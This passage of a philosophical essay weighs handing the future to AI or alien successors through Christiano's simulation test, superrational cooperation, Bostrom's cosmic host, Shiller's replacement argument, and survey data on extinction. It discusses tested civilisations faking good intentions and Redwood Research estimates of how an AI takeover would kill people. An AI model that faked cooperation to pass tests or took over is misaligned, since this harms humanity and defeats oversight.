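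### Choosing a policy before knowing one's place

Even if the exchange benefits everyone who joins it, a civilisation that already controls a region has an obvious reason to back out. Nothing it does can affect simulators in a distant galaxy, so if they are going to give a region to creatures like its members, they will do so whether or not it gives up its region.

Updateless decision theory avoids this problem. An agent that uses it follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned its own position. A civilisation that did not yet know whether it would be real or simulated would choose to swap with others who pass the test, because gambling gives its kind 0.9 of a region on average and swapping gives it 1. It would stick to that policy even after learning that it was real and had a region to lose.

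The argument depends on a test in which distant simulators, who happen to evolve the same kind of civilisation, observe whether it hands over its world when it can. A civilisation that refuses in reality will also refuse in an accurate simulation, and fail the test. Its policy therefore determines how its simulated counterparts fare, even though no signal passes between them.

A critic can still say that a civilisation that knows it is real should act on that knowledge, because by then handing over a region can only be a loss, and the policy it would once have chosen is no longer relevant. Whether this reply is correct is one of the main disputes in decision theory, and Christiano doesn't try to settle it.

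### The version for causal decision theory

Christiano offers a second argument for people who want to choose the act with the best effects. A civilisation deciding whether to simulate aliens can't easily tell whether it is real, because a simulated civilisation undergoing the test would seem to be in the same position. Simulating aliens may take a lot of resources if the civilisation is real, but trying to do so is how it gets out of the simulation if it is in one.

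In the example with 100 civilisations, the ten willing ones run ten simulations each, so there are 100 simulated civilisations as well as the 100 real ones. A civilisation that can't tell which kind it is should think it is 50% likely to be simulated. If it is willing to swap, it has a 50% chance of getting a region worth 1, for an expected value of 0.5. If it refuses, it has a 50% chance of being real and having a gamble worth 0.9, for an expected value of 0.45. Being willing is better by the same ratio as in the updateless version. The 50% doesn't depend on how many civilisations are willing, since 50 willing ones would run only two simulations each.

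This version of the argument fails much more easily than the updateless one. If there were only one simulated civilisation for every nine real ones, willingness would be worth 0.1 and refusal 0.81. The shortcuts that reduce the computation needed for the search could make simulated civilisations this rare, unless the small-scale tests also contained people who thought they were making the real decision. A causal decision theorist who found convincing evidence of being real would stop cooperating at once.

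Christiano acknowledges that the argument depends on how accurately simulators can judge intentions, and on whether a civilisation could seem nice but later defect. Any civilisation that reasoned this way would suspect a test and have a strong motive to fake its answer. It might keep its promise after release only because it feared that the "real world" it had just seen was another simulation.

*Philosophical Cyborg* also objects that Christiano never properly defines "nice". His test does check for a fairly specific kind of niceness, but a narrow one, since a civilisation could be willing to trade places with aliens and still be cruel to its own members.

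### Passing control from one civilisation to the next

A civilisation that takes over might fail to align its own AI and hand control to yet another civilisation. One commenter therefore modelled the scheme as a graph in which each node is a possible civilisation and each arrow shows how likely one civilisation is to pass control to another. Some arrows lead instead to permanent outcomes, such as extinction or a successfully aligned AI. The model resembles PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links between them. A civilisation that uses the model should care about where control finally ends up.

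Generosity is an inadequate test for choosing a recipient. Giving control to a civilisation that would hand it to anyone is equivalent to giving control to a random civilisation. The recipient must check any civilisation it would hand control to, including whether that civilisation checks its own recipients in the same way.

Suppose a careful civilisation has a 50% chance of aligning its AI, a 5% chance of extinction and a 45% chance of handing over to another careful civilisation, and that each later recipient has the same chances. The chance that control ends up with an aligned AI is then 0.50/0.55, or 91%. If the first recipient is instead careless and hands over to anyone, and random civilisations end well 20% of the time, the chance falls to 0.50 + (0.45 × 0.20), or 59%.

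The commenter suggested that civilisations could look for members of a club in which enough members have some chance of solving alignment, those that fail mostly hand over to other members, and outsiders can recognise a member without simulating it in detail. The commenter doubted this was the best possible strategy.

Christiano thought a simpler rule would work, in which we let the simulated civilisation out with a probability equal to the chance that it would follow the same rule. The rule refers to itself, so stating it formally takes some care. The commenter's bigger concern was that nobody understands alien societies well enough to predict whether they would follow it. Making such predictions might be about as hard as alignment, and anyone who could do it might be able to directly align an AI made of evolved minds.

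A further difficulty is that a simulated civilisation has less computing power than its simulators, and any civilisation it simulates has even less. If simulations have to be exact, control can pass only to smaller civilisations. To judge a civilisation of their own size, simulators would have to predict its decision from an incomplete simulation. They couldn't simulate it exactly until just before it handed over control, because an advanced civilisation would be running enormous computations of its own long before then.

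Christiano replied that simulating a human who thinks they have seen the result of a huge computation takes about as much computation as simulating a human brain. The simulators could invent results, try a wide range of them and see how the aliens reacted. They could also recruit some of the aliens to explain how their society made important decisions. This would work well if the choice depended mainly on the aliens' character, but less well if they would change their minds after a discovery that the simulators had not made and so didn't think to invent.

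### Directly and indirectly good successors

Another commenter distinguished directly good successors from indirectly good ones. A directly good successor uses humanity's part of the universe in ways that people value. An indirectly good successor is good because handing control to it "causes" an aligned AI to gain control of some remote region. The commenter put "causes" in quotation marks because the link is decision-theoretic rather than physical.

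A species that wanted only paperclips could be indirectly good. It would fill this region with paperclips, but if it were willing to swap, its counterparts elsewhere would hand their regions to creatures like humans. The gains in the example with 100 civilisations are all indirect in this way, since no kind values what the others do.

The break-even formula can include both sorts of value. Let *v* again be the value of what the successor does here, with aligned AI worth 1 and extinction 0. Let *k* be the number of regions that humanity's willingness to hand over wins, on average, for civilisations like itself. Each of those regions would otherwise have gone to some other willing civilisation. If that civilisation's future would also be worth *v*, winning the region adds 1 − *v*. Handing over is then worth *v* + *k*(1 − *v*), and the break-even risk is

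(1 − *v*)(1 − *k*).

For a successor worth 0.25, the break-even risk is 75% if there is no exchange and about 38% if humanity can expect to win half a region. If it can expect to win a whole region, no risk of extinction is worth taking.

Christiano leaned weakly towards thinking that indirectly good successors matter more, though he found the distinction between direct and indirect value blurry. Someone who imagines choosing before knowing even their own values would see the aliens' success as partly their own, and the two kinds of value would merge. In a later discussion on *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, one participant guessed that perhaps half the value of a future under misaligned AI comes directly from the AI itself and half indirectly, from acausal trade (bargains between agents that can't affect or communicate with each other).

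Someone who accepts this argument may count one intuition twice. A commenter asked Christiano whether the golden rule was about what he valued or about how he made decisions. The commenter's concern was that if Christiano cared about aliens for their own sake and also cooperated with them for updateless reasons, he might end up too nice, or too sure that he ought to be nice. Christiano answered that the intuition came before this distinction. If decision theory turned out to explain the intuition, it would be weaker evidence that he valued aliens directly, and vice versa. He added that he might endorse some forms of double counting.

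The answer matters most for AIs that can't take part in an exchange. If a successor is worth 0.25, giving its preferences half the weight of human ones lowers the break-even risk from 75% to 33%. If people gave its preferences that weight only because they expected something in return, the break-even risk for an AI with nothing to offer would go back up to 75%. But expected returns are unlikely to explain the whole intuition. Many people sympathise with animals in factory farms, even though those animals can't simulate anybody or choose a policy behind a veil of ignorance.

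### Cooperation without simulations

Caspar Oesterheld's argument for cooperation with distant civilisations doesn't require anyone to simulate or test them. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) begins with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who can't communicate receive the same letter, which offers each of them a choice between adding $2 to everyone else's winnings and taking $5. Each person wins more by taking the $5, whatever the others do. But each gets only $5 if everyone takes it, compared with $38 if everyone gives.

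The players know that they think alike, so one who decides to give should expect many of the others to give too, and likewise for taking. Hofstadter called cooperation on this basis superrationality. This reasoning gives a causal decision theorist no reason to cooperate, since one player's choice doesn't affect anyone else's.

Oesterheld applies the idea to a universe or multiverse big enough to contain many agents who reason as humans do but want different things. In his example, you care only about reducing suffering and live where hardly any is left. You could produce one more unit of what you value, or 100 units of what distant agents value by creating a happy society with art and science. Elsewhere, someone who cares mainly about art has plenty of it, but lives among people and animals whose suffering she could easily relieve. If you and she reason alike, your decision to help is evidence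 that she will help too.

How much evidence is enough depends on the price. Let *g* be what an agent gains if the other side helps, and *c* what it gives up by helping. Helping is the better choice when

*g* > *c* / (*P*(C|C) − *P*(C|D)),

where *P*(C|C) is the chance that the other side cooperates if the agent does, and *P*(C|D) is the chance that it cooperates if the agent defects. If each side has an 80% chance of doing whatever the other does, the difference is 0.6, and a favour has to be worth at least 1.67 times its cost. A hundredfold gain needs a difference of only 0.01.

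Handing over the universe is a very large sacrifice. In Christiano's case, a civilisation gives up a gamble worth 0.9 in the hope of a region worth 1, so giving up the gamble has to raise its chance of receiving the region by more than 0.9. Similar ways of thinking could hardly link the choices of two alien species that closely. In Christiano's scheme the test provides the link, because simulators look at what a civilisation would do and reward it accordingly. Without a test, Oesterheld's reasoning supports compromise with other value systems, and favours that require little sacrifice, far better than it supports giving way to them.

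One advantage of exchange between civilisations over ordinary trade is that the agents you help need not be the ones who help you. Oesterheld illustrates this with a long line of players, each of whom can give $5 to the next person or keep $2. Nobody can repay the person who helped them. Players who think alike and don't know their places should still give, because each probably has someone behind them making the same choice.

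If the players know their places, cooperation can collapse. The first player has nobody to receive from and keeps the $2. The second player can predict this and has no reason to give either, and the same reasoning applies to each player after that. Updateless players would all give anyway. Christiano's exchange faces the same difficulty if simulations have to be exact, because the largest civilisation would know that nobody was big enough to simulate it.

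Oesterheld would exclude agents who don't cooperate superrationally, since every cooperator can support that rule without fear of being left out. He thinks stricter rules are risky, because an agent who looks for excuses to exclude others should expect them to do the same. A human policy of ignoring AIs simply because they are AIs would be one of these stricter rules, at least if some AIs reason about cooperation as people do.

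Critics doubt that many agents are similar enough for the argument to matter. One argued that accepting superrationality doesn't make two agents' choices correlated, and that the agents whose decisions are correlated with one's own may be a tiny subset of those who accept it. People also have to guess what distant agents want. Even a correct guess is useless if those agents don't care what happens in this part of the universe.

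Later writers call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. The topic page of that name lists a 2023 paper by Johannes Treutlein that models it and a 2023 series by Lukas Finnveden that applies it to AI. Finnveden asks whether humans can benefit the values of distant AIs, and whether human choices resemble AIs' choices closely enough for cooperation to work. The Center on Long-Term Risk published Oesterheld's paper but no longer prioritises this research, according to its *Overview* of the subject.

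### Bostrom's cosmic host

Christiano and Oesterheld mostly imagine civilisations that trade as equals. In the draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) instead imagines humanity as a newcomer. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more powerful beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be advanced civilisations elsewhere in an enormous universe, the simulators of this one, or gods.

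The members of this host might have agreed on norms, either because they developed similar values or because they predict one another's choices and adjust to them. Bostrom thinks humanity would have reason to respect such norms, partly out of self-interest, since the host might reward or punish humanity for what it does. He also gives moral reasons. If everyone else in a railway sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have a duty to leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it. And if there are moral truths, beings who know far more than humans about everything else probably know more about those too.

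Bostrom concludes that people should make any superintelligence they build a good cosmic citizen, one that cooperates with others and doesn't insist on its own way. It might be free to use some of the resources within its reach for its own purposes, though how much would depend on the norms. Unlike Christiano's good cosmic citizen, Bostrom's could be a human civilisation that kept its own region and behaved modestly.

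The host would probably dislike human extinction, because it may have little influence over a region without superintelligence. A superintelligence could work out what the host wanted and act on it. Bostrom thinks the host would therefore oppose delays that greatly increased the risk of humanity never building one. If that risk stayed low, the host might be happy for humans to solve alignment first, provided the aligned AI was reasonably friendly to it.

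Whether the host would prefer an aligned AI to an unaligned one depends on what each would want. Human wants are fairly easy to satisfy, and Bostrom thinks people would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred. Agents with such wants are easy to coexist with. If failures of alignment usually produce AIs with unlimited and competing wants, the host should want humans to succeed at alignment. If they all produce AIs with the same goal, and most of the host consists of such AIs, it might prefer that humans fail.

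Bostrom also raises a problem for the idea that a successor is fair to other civilisations if it comes from the same distribution as they do. Suppose every existing superintelligence wants high reward for itself. Adding another like this doesn't help the others, who would prefer one that wanted *them* to get high reward. The members of the host might also have very different origins from humans, or give more weight to the wishes of the powerful. For the exchange to work, civilisations therefore need more than a shared distribution; they also need aims that a counterpart elsewhere can fulfil for them.

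The weakness of Bostrom's proposal is that nobody knows what the norms are, because the host, unlike the passengers in the railway compartment, hasn't said what it wants. Bostrom admits that humans know little about these norms and that the host's members might be in conflict. Someone could use an imaginary host to justify almost any AI they already wanted to build. The more modest advice, to make AIs cooperative and easy to satisfy, is sensible even if there is no host, because such AIs would also be easier for humans to live with.

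### AIs that no simulation produced

Nobody will soon make a successor by evolving a civilisation from scratch. *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?*, a later proposal, describes a way to get some of the benefit with fewer resources. Researchers would identify the features of human evolution that most shaped human values and reproduce them in a series of training environments. If alignment still looked hopeless, they would run the programme, perhaps breed the agents to be a little closer to human values, and let them take over before somebody else built something worse.

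This plan aims for a directly good successor and involves no exchange. Like Christiano's version, it carries the risk that the new civilisation will build an unaligned AI of its own. A commenter on the proposal thought this could easily happen after the agents left the simulation. Competition might also favour minds without social instincts, which the agents could build or gradually become.

An AI trained the way companies train them today doesn't start with its own planet, so it never has to choose between handing that planet to aliens and risking extinction. This means no counterparts elsewhere would give their worlds to simulated humans. In the formula, *k* is then close to zero, and the break-even risk for a successor worth 0.25 is again about 75%.

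Similar AIs might still control regions elsewhere, because other civilisations could have built them and lost control. These AIs could set aside some resources for the values of civilisations that had been generous to AIs. If handing over secured a tenth of a region for human values, the break-even risk would fall from 75% to about 68%. Even that gain would require the AIs to reason about cooperation in the right way, care about what happens far away and make decisions closely linked to human ones. Like the first player in Oesterheld's line, an AI that had already seized its region and faced little danger would have no reason to give anything unless it was updateless.

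The exchange argument therefore gives some reason to prefer, among otherwise similar AIs, one that would keep bargains of this kind, but no general reason to hand over to whatever AI people can build. Finding out which AIs would keep such bargains is also harder than in the thought experiment. Christiano's defence of the test relied on the simulated aliens being no smarter than the people watching them, which is unlikely to be true of an AI able to run the universe.

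## What is owed to humanity and to people now alive

The break-even formula gives no special weight to humanity, which has to make the choice, or to the eight billion people alive now. Anyone who followed it strictly would let humanity end as soon as something better could replace it.

### Shiller's argument for artificial replacement

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argued in 2017 that humanity should engineer its own extinction and leave the Earth's resources to artificial creatures with better lives. His case combines five claims:

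1. People will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and self-defeating desires.
3. When people can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at comparatively little cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
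4. Resources are limited, and those that keep humans alive could do more good by sustaining artificial creatures.
5. Humanity can die out in relative comfort, for example if each generation is much smaller than the last.

Shiller rules out force and suicide, and he wouldn't stop anyone from having children. He calls replacement the decent thing to do, but leaves open whether refusing would be wrong.

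He assumes that people could build conscious minds, but accepts that it is very reasonable to doubt whether they could ever know they had succeeded. A mistake would be disastrous, because it would leave the Earth full of machines that feel nothing. If there is only a 50% chance that the creatures are conscious, their lives have to be more than twice as good as human lives for the exchange to be worthwhile.

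The claim about human failings assumes that designers can give an artificial mind whatever character they like. But people who could do that could presumably also build an aligned AI, and would no longer face Christiano's gamble. Shiller's argument is therefore about whether to give up a safe human future for something better. It does not support handing the future to AI on the grounds that alignment is too hard.

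Shiller defends the duty to future generations by starting from a view most people accept, that it is wrong to make ourselves slightly richer by ruining the climate for our descendants, even though a different policy would have led to different people being born. Since nearly any large policy changes who is born, harming future people has to mean choosing a worse-off population over a better-off one. Shiller can't find a principled reason to forbid choosing the worse-off population for a small gain while making it optional to choose the better-off one at a small sacrifice. He adds that most policies have both good and bad effects on the future, so a rule that counted only the bad ones would forbid almost everything.

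This is persuasive when both populations are human. To extend it to machines, Shiller draws on the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who holds that parents should select the child they expect to have the best life. Shiller thinks the same reasoning favours an artificial child over a biological one if the artificial child would have a better life. However, humanity continues when a couple choose between embryos, but it would end if everyone chose artificial children. The comparison therefore works only if nothing important would be lost when humanity ended.

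The claim about resources is much weaker once outer space is available. On a crowded Earth, humans and artificial creatures might compete for land and energy. But if humans needed only a billionth of the reachable universe and the creatures could use the rest, removing the humans would increase the creatures' resources by about one part in a billion, which is a poor reason to end a species.

Shiller also responds to people who think that struggle and weakness give human lives depth. He argues that designers could give artificial lives the right amount of imperfection, including death or a gambling problem if these were good for them. Others would rather improve humans, but he expects that to be harder than starting from scratch. For those who value diversity, he is willing to keep a token number of humans in small communities, in which case humanity would not go extinct.

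### What the last generations would lose

Shiller's claim that dying out would do people little harm is also doubtful. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks people to imagine that they will live a full life, but that a catastrophe will destroy all human life 30 days after they die. Their own lives would be no shorter, but Scheffler expects that most people would feel grief and despair, and that many of their activities would seem pointless to them. Someone working on a cure for cancer, for example, would know that nobody would be around to need it. He concludes that much of what people value now depends on other people living after them.

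In *A good exit*, Handfield considers this loss the most powerful reason to prolong the species. He also discusses James Lenman's comparison with a couple who planned to have children and discover they can't. But humanity can't last forever, so some generation will have to suffer the loss. Lenman thinks that from an impersonal standpoint it makes no obvious difference which generation does.

Handfield replies that delaying extinction still benefits the generation that would otherwise have been last. Those who become the last generation instead don't lose out in the same way, because without the delay they would never have lived. Each generation facing extinction therefore has a reason to postpone it. The loss from being the last generation falls mainly on people living near the end, and it doesn't grow with the number of galaxies humanity could reach. Scheffler's argument can show that extinction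 would be bad for those people without showing that humanity should control the universe.

Shiller thinks the last humans need not despair, because their artificial progeny would keep them company. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher goes further and argues that such progeny could make human lives more meaningful. He starts from Scheffler's claim that later lives sustain the meaning of present ones, and infers that people have reason to make it more likely that somebody like them will carry on. Artificial offspring may be more likely to survive than humans because they could better resist disease and other dangers. Danaher concludes that people have reason to create them, though other obligations might outweigh that reason.

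Danaher's argument applies only to AI offspring that experience the world much as humans do and share many human values, interests and plans. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would outlive humanity without continuing anything people had cared about, so his argument gives no reason to hand the future to it.

His other condition, that the offspring should be free of many human frailties, causes a problem for some of the projects he wants to save. If the offspring can't get cancer, a cure would be as unnecessary as if no one were left. They might still admire the research, but much of medicine, and of the art and religion about ageing and death, might mean little to them.

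The argument also gives people no reason to die out. If humans and their artificial offspring each had an 80% chance of lasting another thousand years, and their fates were independent, there would be a 96% chance that at least one survived. The advantage of having both disappears if the offspring are a serious danger to humans.

### Whether humanity is valuable for its own sake

Most of these arguments are about how good present or future lives are. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) defends the view that people should sustain humanity because it is valuable for its own sake, and contrasts this with sustaining it to increase the number of happy lives. He mentions humanity's capacities for language, rational thought, morality, art and science, and its sense of history.

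On Frick's view, valuing something doesn't commit anyone to making more of it. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, agrees that people can cherish the Great Sphinx without building another, but points out that humans die, so humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old ones. Frick must therefore mean more than that individual humans are valuable, and he has to say what humanity is, apart from the people who make it up at any one time.

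She tests possible answers with three imaginary disasters. In one, a man and a woman survive but can't rebuild the population. In another, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason. In the third, everybody lives in misery. Members of the species are still alive in all three cases, yet many people would say that humanity had ended.

If reason, culture and flourishing are what matter, machines might have them too. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and the philosopher Toby Ord would include any new kind of moral agent that humans gave rise to. Under these definitions, replacement by the right kind of AI would not count as extinction.

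Finneron-Burns rejects this result and defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She concludes that the continuation of intelligent life without humans would be no better than human extinction. In the break-even formula, this makes *v* equal to *e* and the break-even risk 100%, so people should accept any risk short of certain extinction rather than accept a successor that leaves no humans.

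She includes human bodies because people feel a kinship with their own kind. This explains why the end of humanity would be a loss to them, but not why a universe full of happy artificial scientists and musicians would be no better than an empty one. It seems more plausible that something irreplaceable would be lost but much value would remain. In that case *v* is lower than it would otherwise be, but still above *e*.

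Her conclusion also applies only if humans disappear. If a successor took control and humans went on flourishing on Earth, humanity would survive even by her definition, although it would no longer direct the wider future. Christiano's gamble has a 10% chance of ending humanity, so people who want above all to conserve humanity should prefer a handover that gives humans more than a 90% chance of surviving and flourishing.

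### Loyalty to the species

Shiller compares attachment to one's own species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. Bernard Williams took a different view in his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006), which Grau explains and defends in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016).

Williams thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which humans, or anything else, could be important. People can give humans special consideration because humans matter more to us, without claiming that humans have cosmic importance. Many philosophers would base that consideration on properties such as sentience or rationality instead of species membership, but they then have to explain why those properties matter. If the properties matter because people care about them, then humanity matters for the same reason, since people care about it too.

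Williams imagines that aliens arrive who are wiser and morally better than humans. They conclude that the universe would be better if they removed human prejudices, or removed humans altogether. He suspects that people who give no weight to being human would have to help the aliens. He compares those who resist to a cultural or ethnic group defending its identity against another group that wants to dominate or assimilate it.

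Some would doubt that moral aliens would behave like this. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a post on an advocacy site, expects an advanced and moral civilisation to adopt a rule against interfering with others. People would face the question Williams thought was left, "Which side are you on?", only if the aliens were malevolent. This objection makes Williams's scenario less likely but doesn't answer his question, which was what people should do if the aliens were right about the greater good.

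The comparison with ethnic loyalty also helps his critics, because people have used such loyalty to excuse terrible things. Savulescu argues that species is as arbitrary as race, since it is defined by genes or the ability to interbreed. The philosopher Peter Singer thinks people should set aside their tribal instincts and accept their own removal if a fair and well-informed judge found no other way to avoid much greater injustice and misery.

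Grau replies that Williams has in mind the everyday idea of a human being rather than the biological one. Savulescu imagines discovering that half the people on Earth are made of silicon instead of carbon. He thinks nobody would care much, and concludes that species doesn't matter. Grau thinks it shows that people would still regard their silicon neighbours as human.

This is a good answer to the charge that loyalty to humanity is loyalty to a set of genes. But if silicon people can be human in the sense that matters, then perhaps artificial people who grow up among humans and share their way of life can be too. Grau's defence of Williams would then give less reason to resist Danaher's artificial offspring than to resist an AI that takes no part in human life.

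People can also justify resisting the aliens without appealing to any special loyalty to humanity, because killing someone to improve the universe violates that person's rights. Loyalty matters more if nobody dies, as in Shiller's gradual replacement or when the aliens painlessly change human culture. Even then, it is a far better reason to defend a way of life than to claim 20 billion galaxies. If the aliens offered to leave humans in peace and take only the distant stars, a loyal person would also have reason to accept rather than run a 10% risk of extinction by refusing.

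### Three positions on extinction

Philosophers disagree about what makes extinction bad. Some think it is bad only because of how it happens, for instance if people suffer or die early. Others think it is also bad because of what it prevents, such as future happiness, scientific discoveries or the continuation of humanity. A few think a world without humans would be better, though most of them still condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

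Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, describe a similar contrast between Finneron-Burns and Frick. In her earlier work, Finneron-Burns held that extinction is wrong because it harms people who already exist, such as by causing premature death, while Frick holds that it is wrong because of what it means for humanity as a whole. Both deny that extinction wrongs people who will never be born, since nobody has an interest in being brought into existence.

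A misaligned superintelligence could end humanity by killing everyone, or by using honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children.

| What happens | Bad only in how it happens | Also bad for what it prevents | A world without humans is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI kills everyone and creates nothing of value | Terrible because of the deaths | Far worse than the deaths alone | The killing is terrible, but the result is an improvement |
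| An AI honestly persuades everyone to stop having children | Not bad if nobody suffers for it | A huge loss | Good |
| People freely choose to let artificial successors replace them | Not bad if nobody suffers for it | Depends on what the successors carry on | Depends on whether the successors cause the same harms as humans |

The distant future matters very little to people who think extinction is bad only because of how it happens, so they should compare the gamble and the handover mainly by how many people each would kill. People who also count what extinction prevents can reach the opposite answer. Mogensen observes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early, but in that case others will live after them.

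That observation shows why extinction may be bad for reasons beyond the deaths involved, but it doesn't make killing any more acceptable, since a murderer can't excuse himself by pointing out that his victim would have died anyway.

### How many people would die

Judging outcomes by total welfare across the universe gives very little protection to people alive today. Nine stars that each supported a billion happy beings would hold more beings than there are humans now, and about 10²² stars are within reach. Anyone who adds up welfare this way should therefore be willing to sacrifice everyone now alive for a tiny improvement in how the stars are used. People who find this monstrous must either give the living extra weight or hold that killing them is wrong whatever the benefit.

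How a successor comes to power matters greatly to people now alive. Redwood Research estimates that an AI takeover would kill about half of humanity, and the largest of several dangers behind that estimate is industrial growth. AIs that don't care about humans might cover the planet with factories, boil the oceans or dismantle the Earth for materials. Redwood gives this about a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of humanity and a 15% chance of killing everyone. The AIs might also kill people to make the takeover succeed, which would kill about a quarter of people on average if industrial growth hadn't already caused extinction. Less likely, they might want to kill people or do something just as bad to them.

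The estimate's definition of death includes an AI changing people so much, without their informed consent, that they become extremely different. By that definition, Williams's aliens might kill people by painlessly correcting their prejudices.

Redwood Research doesn't expect industrial growth to cause an even higher toll, because the AIs would give up so little by sparing humans. Doing so would probably delay their expansion by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources they would eventually control. Redwood Research estimates an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either because they care a little or because someone else would reward them for it. It puts the chance that a slight motive isn't enough at about 20%, perhaps because the AIs are impatient, are competing with one another or never get round to acting on it. That leaves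 roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and is sufficient.

One reader accepted the reasoning but gave only a 10–15% chance that AIs would have even a slight motive to spare humanity. He thought training good enough to make an AI care about real humans would probably also have prevented the takeover. If he is right and the 20% failure rate still applies, such motives would save humanity only about one time in ten. The disagreement is hard to settle because it depends on the motives of AIs nobody has built and on how aliens might bargain with them.

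These figures help compare gambling with handing over. Suppose holding out for aligned AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 20% chance of ending in a takeover that kills half of humanity on average. The expected death toll is 20% of people now alive, or 1.6 billion. For a successor with a 5% chance of killing everyone, it would be 400 million. Obligations to the living would then favour handing over, even if the successor used the galaxies rather badly.

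Handing over to an AI as indifferent as the ones in the estimate would instead kill more people than holding out. Redwood Research thinks industrial growth alone would kill about 30% of people on average, compared with 20% from holding out. A peaceful handover would remove the need to kill people in a struggle for power, but it would not stop a careless successor from destroying the Earth later.

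Expected deaths may not be the only thing to compare. Many people think it is worse to kill than to fail to prevent a death, and those who install a dangerous successor share responsibility for what it does. People who hold out for aligned AI may be much less responsible for a war that someone else starts while they wait, but they still bear some responsibility if they knew about the danger and had a safer option.

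### What a reserved share would secure

A tiny part of the universe would be plenty for everyone now alive. One billionth of it would be about 20 galaxies or 10 trillion stars, which is more than a thousand stars per person. Even a trillionth would be slightly more than one star each. Anyone who mainly wants living people and their families to flourish should therefore care much more about whether a successor would respect such a share than about its size.

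An AI might spare people without giving them a share of the stars. The reader who doubted Redwood Research's figures imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for each human it kills, gains 10 units by giving a star to humans and gains 1,000 by using the star for its own ends. This AI would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people. But it would never give humans a star they didn't need, because it would get a hundred times as much value by keeping it.

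People in such a world might live comfortably on Earth for as long as the AI allowed. They would have no power to expand, and perhaps no way to object if the AI moved them into a shelter or uploaded their minds to save resources. Redwood Research thinks that keeping humans only as uploads might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources. Preserving the Earth as well would take more, though probably still less than a billionth. A reserve meant to protect human life as people know it would therefore have to include the planet and its living things, and give people a right not to be uploaded without consent.

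### Who could consent

A handover that required everyone's consent could never happen. Even if 99.99% of the world's eight billion people agreed, 800,000 would still object, and children and future generations could not give informed consent.

Different parts of a handover may need different kinds of consent. Killing people or altering their minds should require the agreement of each person affected, not just a majority. Putting an AI in charge of governments is more like adopting a new constitution, which a large majority might be entitled to do if those who disagreed kept their rights. Sending AIs to distant galaxies takes nothing that anyone already has, though it closes off an option their descendants might have wanted.

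Holding out also exposes people to danger without their consent. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's principle that people should avoid exposing others to serious harm they haven't agreed to counts against both options, but favours whichever is safer for the people involved. The principle also makes it hard to justify letting a single company choose for everyone, especially if that company would profit from one of the answers.

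Shiller tries to avoid the problem by making replacement voluntary. A voluntary programme could make humanity much smaller, but it probably couldn't end it. If even 1% of people kept having enough children to maintain their numbers, there would still be about 80 million humans. Extinction would require almost everyone in every generation to choose replacement, or somebody to stop the rest from having children.

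### What the public thinks of extinction

Experiments suggest that most people would not agree to humanity's end. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 183 Americans for *The Psychology of Existential Risk* and found that 78% considered human extinction bad. They then used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to test whether people thought it was uniquely bad. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Most ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers asked those who did whether the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying was greater or smaller than the difference between 80% and everyone dying.

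If only deaths matter, the gap between 0% and 80% of people dying is four times as large as the gap between 80% and 100%. Someone who thinks the second gap is larger must also care about something that only extinction would destroy.

The researchers gave 1,251 British participants one of five versions of the question and repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They also gave two of the versions to 196 Oxford students. The table shows how many of those who gave the expected ranking thought the final 20% made the greater difference.

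| Version | British participants | American participants | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Survivors' descendants will have a very long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

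Schubert and his colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term future. Reminding people about the future raised the figure substantially in both countries, which supports this interpretation. The evidence from infertility is less clear, because the American result was not statistically significant.

The version with a wonderful future changed several things at once. In it, the future held no war, crime or sadness, and extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. So the result can't show whether people cared most about happiness, culture or the survival of their own species. Someone moved mainly by the loss of culture might accept a successor that preserved it, but someone who wanted humans to survive would not.

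*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found similar attitudes in the United States and China. Among 185 Americans, 69% said extinction within a century would be bad, 7% good and 25% neither. Among 143 Chinese participants, the figures were 70%, 9% and 21%. The reasons American participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. On average, people considered extinction bad even if it caused no suffering, which suggests that many object to more than how it would happen.

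Most people nonetheless gave extinction a lower priority than everyday problems. In another American sample, reducing the risk of extinction ranked sixth out of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. In an experiment with 1,000 people, first asking participants about a risk to a city of a million lowered the median threshold from 20% to 9.5%, but participants gave extinction no higher priority when they compared it directly with other issues.

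These surveys were about extinction in general, so they are only indirect evidence of what people think about replacement. People who regret the loss of human progress might be content with artificial successors who continued it. Those who think they have a duty to future generations might be thinking only of human ones. But fewer than one in ten respondents considered extinction good, so advocates of replacement can't assume that the public agrees with them.

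### Public advocates of replacement

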